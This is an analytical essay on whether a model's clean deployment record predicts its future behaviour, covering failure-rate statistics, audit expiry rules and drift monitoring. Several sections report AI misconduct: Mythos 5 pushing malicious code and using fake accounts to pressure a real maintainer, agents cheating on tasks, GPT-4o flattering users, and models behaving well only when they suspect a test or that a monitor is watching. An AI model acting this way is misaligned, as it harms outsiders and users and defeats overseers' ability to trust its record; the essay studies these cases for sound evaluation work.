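Replaying old conversations through a new model shows how it handles the situations in those conversations. The most serious worries about a frontier model (one of the most capable available) often concern situations that never came up in past use. A developer may point to a clean record, a long period of use in which nobody found a serious incident. How well that record predicts future behavior depends on how rare the failure is, whether the model had the opportunity to fail, whether it had a reason to behave well, and how closely the next use and the next model resemble the previous ones.

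### Failures too rare to appear

Suppose a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations. A sample of 1 million has about a 10% chance of containing at least one case (1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000). An auditor will probably find nothing, yet the failure will happen about 100 times in the next billion conversations. By the rule of three, a million conversations without a failure support only the claim that the rate is below about 3 in a million, which still allows up to about 3,000 failures in a billion.

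That bound assumes the auditor notices every failure. If the auditor catches only a share d of them, the bound on the true rate rises from 3/n to 3/(d × n).

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search that missed an incident. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. A fourth, from January 2026, was in a set of transcripts with internet access that the scan had left out. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A filter flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

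Finding all four known incidents is weak evidence that the search works, because a method that caught only 47% of such incidents would still have a 5% chance of finding all four. Known incidents may also be the easiest to find.

The choice of denominator matters even more. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is one in 120 million, while three in 141,000 is one in 47,000. All four happened in tests built by the same partner, where a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the internet although its instructions described a simulation. The 481 million transcripts include many kinds of work in which this could hardly have happened, so the lower rate is a poor guide to the next cybersecurity test.

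Any overall failure rate has this weakness because it averages over situations. Suppose one conversation in a million puts a model in a particular situation, and the model fails in 10% of those cases. The overall rate is one in 10 million. If a new product puts the model in that situation in 1% of conversations, the rate rises to one in 1,000, even though the model hasn't changed.

### New abilities, tools and permissions

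A new tool or permission can cause such a change immediately. If a model could only draft emails last year, records from that year don't show what it does when it can send them.

Even a model's measured abilities depend on the software around it. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup of ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) quotes ARC Prize, which runs the test, as reporting that the model scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. A record made with the standard setup would have understated what the same model could do with better software.

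Computing budgets have a similar effect. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in 2026 that raising the usual limits on an agent's computing changes its measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve. A model's failure to do something dangerous last year may therefore partly reflect the tools and computing budget it had then.

A test can also give a model more freedom than it will have in deployment. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that its results don't reflect public deployment, because the institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Someone deciding on a particular use needs results from a setup with the same tools, limits and safeguards. If the worry is misuse by people who get round the safeguards, they need results from a deliberately more permissive setup.

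### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A record can also look clean because nobody measured the behaviour that went wrong. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that the company released in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

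Before release, offline tests of areas such as mathematics, coding and personality generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small number of users and compares their reactions with other users', people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed that risk for some time, yet none of its launch tests tracked it. The company released the model because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

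A larger A/B test would probably not have helped. People can enjoy flattery, so their approval may rise as sycophancy gets worse. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal for the update, then used the same kind of rating to check the model in A/B tests.

According to OpenAI, people had also come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had a year earlier. An audit of early 2024 use would have included fewer of the conversations in which sycophancy does the most harm.

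After monitoring real use for two days, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. A record of real use is good for finding a fault that affects many conversations, if someone looks for it or users complain.

### An incident in a UK cybersecurity test

In July 2026, AISI was testing models on cybersecurity challenges that required them to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the conditions were deliberately permissive, with access to the open internet and some safety filters off. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test, and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK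 cyber test*.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%). That rate is not an estimate for ordinary use, where models seldom face a nearly impossible hacking task with their safeguards off.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI's study of the incident, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested how widespread the behaviour was. They put eight models through 100 simulated challenges. Each challenge began with a summary of earlier failed attempts, as in the real incident, and the researchers recorded whether the model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. When a model did not try, they searched its written reasoning for the main reason.

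| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
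| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical barriers |

The same clean result means different things for GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 because their stated reasons differed. Opus 5.5 mostly cited the limits of the task or the harm, while GPT-5.5 mostly cited obstacles. In other models, the obstacles included blocked email and a failed attempt to create an account. If a customer removed the obstacles, GPT-5.5's result of zero would no longer be good evidence of how it would behave. The reasons were often mixed, and the researchers classified them, so the last column is only indicative.

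The setup affected these figures too. Opus 4.8 ran out of room for text in 153 of its 200 runs before reaching the planned number of turns, and Järviniemi and colleagues think it might have attacked more often in longer tests.

### When a model may have a reason to behave well

A model that behaves well everywhere can have the same clean record as one that behaves well only when it suspects a test, or when misbehaviour would be caught or gain it nothing. If the record contains only situations in which both would behave well, auditors can't use it to tell the two apart, however long it is.

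The best reply is that a long and varied record contains many situations in which the second model would probably have slipped. Suppose a bad disposition would show itself in a fraction q of conversations. After n independent conversations without a sign of it, the odds that the model has the disposition shrink to

(1 − q)ⁿ × the original odds.

If q is one in 100,000 and n is 1 million, the odds shrink by a factor of about 22,000. If q is one in 10 million, they shrink by only about 10%. If the disposition appears only in a situation that has never arisen, q is zero and the odds don't change.

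A clean record rules out most dispositions that would show in ordinary use, including many that a model might be trying to hide, but it does little to rule out one with a rare and specific trigger. People who find the record reassuring tend to think such dispositions are unlikely to arise in training, or that a model could not recognise its trigger reliably enough to avoid mistakes. Someone who disagrees only has to identify one important kind of situation missing from the record, such as control of a system that no earlier model could access.

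There is evidence that models mistake real use for a simulation. Mythos 5 often concluded that the real maintainer was a simulated character. In OpenAI's real internal traffic, the rate of simulation awareness was 0.76%. At that rate, a model that misbehaves whenever it thinks nothing is real would have about 7,600 occasions to misbehave in a million tasks. These mistakes make a record of real use more informative about conditional behaviour than a set of obvious tests.

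*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue from the evaluation organisation METR, further supports the reply. None of its incidents involved an agent that effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught all of them. But the catalogue covers only known incidents, so it can't include any whose traces an agent had successfully removed. Monitoring can also fail when the traces remain. Järviniemi and colleagues report that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in a different incident, because the model's reasoning made its actions seem acceptable.

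The newer models in AISI's study provide evidence for the worry. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test (a test of whether it behaves as intended) in only 2% of runs, while later Anthropic models raised it much more often and attacked much less. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or recognition of the test explains the improvement. AISI's data can't settle the disagreement, because a model that had learned to respect limits and one that had learned to spot tests would both have scored close to zero.

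A model's suspicion that a test is simulated can also inflate a result. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% attack rate may overstate what it would do on the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues would still count such attacks as important evidence, because they broke the task's limits and because models have also said that real targets were simulated.

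Separating the explanations requires tests that models rarely distinguish from real use. Deployment simulation largely achieves this for chat, but AISI's long hacking challenges are harder to disguise.

### From one situation to another

Another part of AISI's study shows how poorly a model's answers can predict its actions. Agents on long tasks work from a summary of their earlier steps. The researchers took Mythos 5's summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They then either let the model continue in a simulation or asked it about the situation.

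With about four additions, Mythos 5 began to answer more than half the time that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when it carried on with the task, it continued the attack in all 25 runs, even with all 16 additions. A further section with an instruction not to attack reduced this to three of 25.

Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they answered that doing so would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear in just three models. Still, an employer or regulator who audited Mythos 5 by asking it questions would have had little warning of what it did as an agent.

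Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training carried over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, but they can't test this because they lack information about the training. Jack Lindsey, writing for Anthropic's interpretability team, makes a similar point in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. If that is right, a million customer-service conversations without problems are weak evidence about how a model will behave when it manages servers.

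Results from other tests also fail to line up:

- Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, found no confirmed sabotage of safety research by four frontier models. This was less than four months before the July incident, which involved a different kind of task.
- GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code in AISI's 500 simulated runs. In the institute's tests of cyber capability, it tried to cheat in 54 of 475 runs, or 11.4%, according to 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*, a Chinese news report.
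- Opus 5.5 also had a clean result in the simulated attacks. On ordinary tasks set by the security company Gray Swan, it cheated in 4.1% of runs, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

These results are compatible, because searching for an answer online is much milder than attacking a stranger's software. They show that a finding of "no misbehaviour" needs to specify the misbehaviour and the task.

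### From one model to its relatives

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, compares models on the same tasks and measures cheating across 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives the example of an agent that had to free space on a shared system and deleted a file another team was using.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
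|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

A model's developer gives some indication of how often it will cheat, since OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates. But among the three Google models, the highest rate is almost eight times the lowest. Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen came out within a week of each other, and one cheated more than twice as often as the other. A company that had used Neon without trouble would have had little reason to expect the same from Hydrogen.

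The Mythos models vary even more. In AISI's cheating tests from July, Mythos Preview had the lowest rate of the five models, 7.8%. In the attack study, Mythos 5 then had the highest rate of the eight models, and Mythos 5.1 had one of the lowest.

### Citing an earlier model's uneventful deployment

A developer can argue in a risk assessment that millions of people used the previous model without a serious incident, so the new one, built in a similar way, will probably be safe too. This argument has some force because successive models often share training methods and data, and in OpenAI's chat traffic the previous model's rate of misbehaviour was typically within a factor of about 1.5 of the next one's.

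That figure comes from fairly common misbehaviour in ordinary chat. AISI's attack rates changed much more from one model to the next. They rose from 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 32% for GPT-6 Astra, and fell from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. GPT-5.5 had no attacks in 500 runs, which by the rule of three puts its rate in those tests below about 0.6%, or below about 3% if the 100 scenarios are the independent units. That evidence about GPT-5.5 was sound, but its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, still had a rate of 7%.

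A large number of past conversations can make the argument from past use look stronger than it is. When the concern is that training will give the next model a dangerous disposition, each earlier model is one observation, whether it served a thousand people or a billion. Suppose a developer has released ten models and none had such a disposition. If each release carried the same independent risk, the data would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a risk of up to 26% for the eleventh. A minor update deserves a lower estimate than a newly trained model, but the developer has to justify that estimate with evidence about the training and the new model.

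Developers can also misjudge which updates are minor. OpenAI expected the April 2025 update to GPT-4o to be fairly subtle, and concluded afterwards that there is no such thing as a small launch.

The earlier deployment is more useful for forecasting when the developer runs the old and new models through the same tests. If the tests would have predicted the old model's good record, and the new model does equally well without recognising more often that it is being tested, the old record supports a forecast for similar use. The developer also has to show that the old model was capable of causing a serious incident and that people would have found one if it had happened. An uneventful year may mean only that the old model could not have carried out an attack. A more capable successor might then be the first model able to act on a disposition to attack.

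## Setting the expiry date, the triggers for a new audit and the monitoring

Even an audit that supports a good forecast today will eventually go out of date, so anyone who relies on it should decide beforehand when to stop. They can stop after a fixed term, when something important changes, or when ongoing measurements get worse.

| Scheme | Best case | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed term | Changes are slow or hard to observe | The tool changes soon after the audit |
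| Expiry on change | The user learns of every important change | Nobody notices the change, or someone with an interest in calling it minor decides |
| Continuous monitoring | There are many cases and outcomes arrive quickly | Failures are rare or outcomes arrive late |

### Fixed terms

New York City's bias audits expire after a fixed term of one year. This is easy to enforce because an inspector needs only the audit's date and doesn't have to rely on a vendor admitting that it has changed the tool. The fixed term also limits the damage from slow drift, which has no single event to mark it. But the law doesn't list any changes that require a new audit before the year ends.

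An organisation that knows its usual rate of drift can calculate a better expiry date for an audit. Suppose a hospital's risk model is correct now, the true risk falls by 7% a year (as with EuroSCORE), and the hospital can tolerate predictions up to 15% too high. The model will reach that limit after about two years. If the audited records were already a year old on average when the auditor signed the report, only about one year is left.

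The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. It covers companies that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year and have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes the law, signed on 6 July 2026, as the first in any US state to require third-party audits of AI models.

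The Illinois auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with its duties on safety frameworks (documented procedures for managing catastrophic risks) and assesses the company's internal controls. A company's procedures can outlast several models, so a year is a more reasonable term for the auditor's findings than for a measurement of one model's behaviour.

### Expiry when something changes

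The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have it assessed again, as if it were new, after a substantial modification. This is a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. *Recital 128* gives a change of operating system or software architecture as an example. It exempts changes in systems that keep learning during use, if the provider planned those changes and the original assessment covered them.

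It can be hard to tell whether a change is substantial. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels think tank, imagines a retailer with a tool for screening applicants to entry-level jobs. Using it to judge current employees for promotion, with new data and video analysis, would probably count. The report finds these changes less clear:

- the retailer applies the tool to all its vacancies
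- it retrains the model on the latest 12 months of applications
- it lowers the cut-off for the shortlist
- the vendor replaces the underlying language model with a newer version.

Any of these could change an impact ratio, so an employer has reason to repeat its tests even when the law doesn't require a new assessment. CERRE also points out that providers can choose how broadly to define the original assessment, and a broad definition allows more updates without a new assessment. CERRE members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to the series, though CERRE says they bear no responsibility for the content.

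These rules do not yet apply to hiring tools. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, and the high-risk requirements for employment systems will now apply from 2 December 2027 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). A system already on the market by then stays exempt until its design changes significantly, which could give its vendor a reason to put off a useful redesign.

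The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices agree on changes with it in advance. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely effects. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application for each one. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the guidance explains when a change still needs a new application.

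This works well when the maker controls the model. If the maker rents it, the provider may make changes that the plan doesn't describe. The plan could still require every replacement model to pass a fixed test before it receives patients' data. The FDA has not settled how to regulate devices that use generative AI. In August 2026, it asked for feedback on this, including how to monitor the devices after release (FDA, 2026).

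AI laboratories have used both events and time limits to trigger new assessments. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 called for a new comprehensive assessment when a model was notably more capable than the last one assessed, meaning a fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods). It also called for one after six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to run new tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Both companies have since revised their frameworks, so these triggers may have changed.

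The Illinois law will require large developers to publish what triggers an update to their frameworks and how they decide that a model is "substantially modified". They will have to publish a new risk summary before or when they release such a model. Each developer therefore sets the definition that determines when it has to do this extra work.

Other proposals would give outsiders a larger role. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre discusses measuring how much a general-purpose model's behaviour changes after a modification, to help decide whether the modified model counts as a new one. In January 2026, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues proposed four levels of assurance for third-party audits of frontier AI, ranging from time-limited audits of a system to continuous verification. A reader could tell from the level whether a finding describes a limited period or someone is still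 checking it.

The trigger also has to cover changes in how people use a system. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) describes a model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center that predicts suicidal thoughts or attempts within 30 days. In its first year, staff had to screen about 19 flagged patients to find one true case. In February 2021 the hospital began using the model on a much broader group of patients, and the number rose to 136. Among the kind of patients it was first used on, the number was about 22.

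Checking each system separately can miss a change that spreads from one to another. In another CERRE example, a hospital's surgical risk model sends scores to a second system, which uses them to set its alarm thresholds after surgery. An approved update makes the first model more accurate for elderly patients but changes the range of its scores. The second system may now raise alarms at the wrong times, although nobody has changed it. A hospital should therefore list the systems that use a model's output and retest them when the model changes.

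### Continuous monitoring

Continuous monitoring can detect sudden changes that a fixed term may miss and unannounced changes in the world that a list of trigger events may miss. Vadlamani and colleagues argue for treating audits as a continuing estimate of the risk that a system breaks a set limit, such as a minimum impact ratio, but acknowledge that outcomes may arrive late or never.

Article 72 of the AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime. Under the amended text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan.

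Monitoring results also need interpretation. Davis, Walsh and Matheny tracked a second Vanderbilt model, which predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days. The ratio of observed to expected readmissions varied without a clear trend for two and a half years, then may have begun to fall. That could mean care had improved or the model had become less well calibrated. A fall could be good news for a hospital that uses the model to measure its quality of care, but a reason to recalibrate for a doctor who uses it to decide which patients need extra help.

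### How quickly monitoring can detect a change

Suppose an organisation compares the failure rate in the audit period, p₁, with the rate in a later period, p₂. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level, it needs about this many checked cases in each period:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The number 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and 0.84 to the 80% chance of detection. The last column of the table assumes that staff check 500 cases a month.

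| Change | Cases needed in each period | Time to collect the later cases |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate from 1% to 1.5% | 7,700 | 15.5 months |
| Failure rate from 1% to 2% | 2,300 | 4.6 months |
| Failure rate from 1% to 3% | 770 | 1.5 months |
| Selection rate from 40% to 35% | 1,500 | 2.9 months |

This test would take about 15.5 months to reliably detect a 50% rise in a 1% failure rate, so a one-year audit would expire first. If the tool handled 10,000 cases a month, the rise would cause about 775 extra failures in that time. Checking 2,000 cases a month would shorten the wait to about four months. Any delay in learning the outcome adds to the wait, so a lender that counts defaults over 12 months would need at least another year.

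A larger audit also reduces the number of new cases needed. If the organisation already knew the old rate precisely, it would need to check only about 3,500 new cases, which would take seven months.

### False alarms from repeated tests

Each monthly test adds another chance of a false alarm. If nothing has changed and the organisation tests each month's results separately at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. With five independent groups, it is about 95%. Testing all the cases so far each month, instead of only the new ones, lowers the chance for one group to about 20%, because the tests share most of their data.

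The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of planned tests. With 12 tests, each would need a p-value below about 0.004. This keeps the total risk at 5% or less but makes real changes harder to detect.

Group-sequential designs, which come from clinical trials, divide the 5% more efficiently. The O'Brien–Fleming design with four equally spaced tests of the accumulated data requires a difference of 4.05 standard errors to raise an alarm at the first test, 2.86 at the second, 2.34 at the third and 2.02 at the fourth. A very large change can raise an alarm after three months, and the final test is almost as sensitive as a single test with a threshold of 1.96.

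*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) also lists confidence sequences, which are intervals that stay valid however often someone looks at the data. They suit an organisation that can't plan its tests in advance, but one common version is about one and a half times as wide as an ordinary 95% interval, even at its most favourable sample size.

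The cumulative sum (CUSUM), which Feng and colleagues adapted for untreated patients, often detects a lasting change faster. To look for a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 1.5%, the monitor adds ln(1.5/1), or 0.405, for each failure and subtracts about 0.005 for each success. The total never goes below zero. With an alarm limit of about 3.4 and 500 cases a month, false alarms will occur about once every five years. A real rise to 1.5% will trigger an alarm after about 2,300 cases on average, or 4.6 months.

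This speed depends on knowing the old rate. An audit that found 30 failures in 3,000 cases can't rule out a true rate of 1.2%, and at that rate false alarms would come about every 14 months. The calculation also treats failures as independent, so a single software fault that affects many cases in one week could trigger an alarm.

A monitor can also miss a gradual decline. Lonkar warns that each update in a series can look acceptable while the system becomes worse than it was at the start. If an employer allows a 3-point fall in the selection rate at each of four updates and always compares the tool with its previous version, the rate could fall by 12 points. Comparing every version with the one the auditor measured would reveal the full fall.

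Lonkar adds that a test sample loses its value once developers have used its results to improve the system. An employer should therefore save some cases that the vendor never sees. The paper's methods are based on theory and a simulation, so they still need a trial on a working system.

### A worked decision

Suppose a New York employer screens CVs with a vendor's tool. The vendor sends each CV to a hosted language model, which it specifies by a dated name, and the tool selects everyone who scores at least 70 out of 100. An auditor finishes a bias audit on 1 December 2026, using 6,000 applications from November 2025 to October 2026. The tool selected 1,440 of 3,000 men (48%) and 1,290 of 3,000 women (43%), so the women's impact ratio is 0.90.

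| Check | Finding | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chance error, women | Prediction interval 0.83 to 0.97 | Passes |
| Chance error, Native American applicants | 24 of 60 selected, ratio 0.83, confidence interval 0.61 to 1.14 | Inconclusive |
| Model | Replay matches the audit, but the provider will shut the model down on 31 May 2027 | Passes until then |
| Data feed | 300 saved inputs match fresh extractions from the same CVs | Passes |
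| Applicants | The employer will start to hire delivery drivers in March 2027, and the audit covered none | Fails for drivers |
| Outcomes | The only study linking scores to job performance dates from early 2022 | Fails |

For the replay, the vendor reran 1,500 women's and 1,500 men's CVs. The employer had set a margin of 2.5 points for each group. Even if the women's rate fell and the men's rose by the full margin, the ratio would be 40.5 / 50.5, or 0.80. In the replay, the women's rate fell by 1.0 point (90% interval from a fall of 2.1 to a rise of 0.1) and the men's by 0.6 points (from a fall of 1.7 to a rise of 0.5). Both intervals are within the margin.

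The city's one-year term would run to 1 December 2027, but the employer has good grounds to rely on the audit only until 31 May 2027, when the audited model will no longer be available. Until then, the employer can rely on the comparison between women and men for the kinds of job the audit covered. It can't use the audit to claim that the tool treats Native American applicants fairly or selects good workers. Waiting for another 60 Native American applicants would add little evidence. A test that changes only the signs of ethnicity in saved CVs could provide evidence much sooner. A new study of job performance should use people who applied with current writing tools.

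Some events should end or limit this reliance before 31 May:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| The provider redirects or withdraws the model early | Stop relying on the audit and test the replacement |
| The served-model string changes | Replay the saved CVs within a week and stop if a result falls outside the margin |
| The vendor changes its instructions or the software that reads CVs | Replay from the original files before using the new version |
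| The employer moves the cut-off from 70 | Recalculate the ratios and intervals from the saved scores |
| The employer advertises a new kind of job | Keep the tool off that job until it has passed a test on realistic applications |
| A monthly replay falls outside the margin, or live selection rates cross the quarterly alarm limit | Stop relying on the audit and look for the cause |

The monthly replay matters because changes take longer to detect in live results. If the women's selection rate fell from 43% to 38.4% and the men's rate stayed the same, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's would fall to 0.80. With 250 female applicants a month, the employer would need about five months of applications for an 80% chance of detecting that fall with a single test. A replay can detect a similar change in the model within a day. The employer still needs the live results because replaying saved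 CVs can't detect a change in who applies.

In April 2027, the vendor can run the old model and its successor on the same CVs in the same week. If the successor stays within the margin, the employer has reasonable grounds to start using it, but it has no past use to audit yet. At 500 applications a month, the employer will have 3,000 by the end of November, enough to audit the successor retrospectively.
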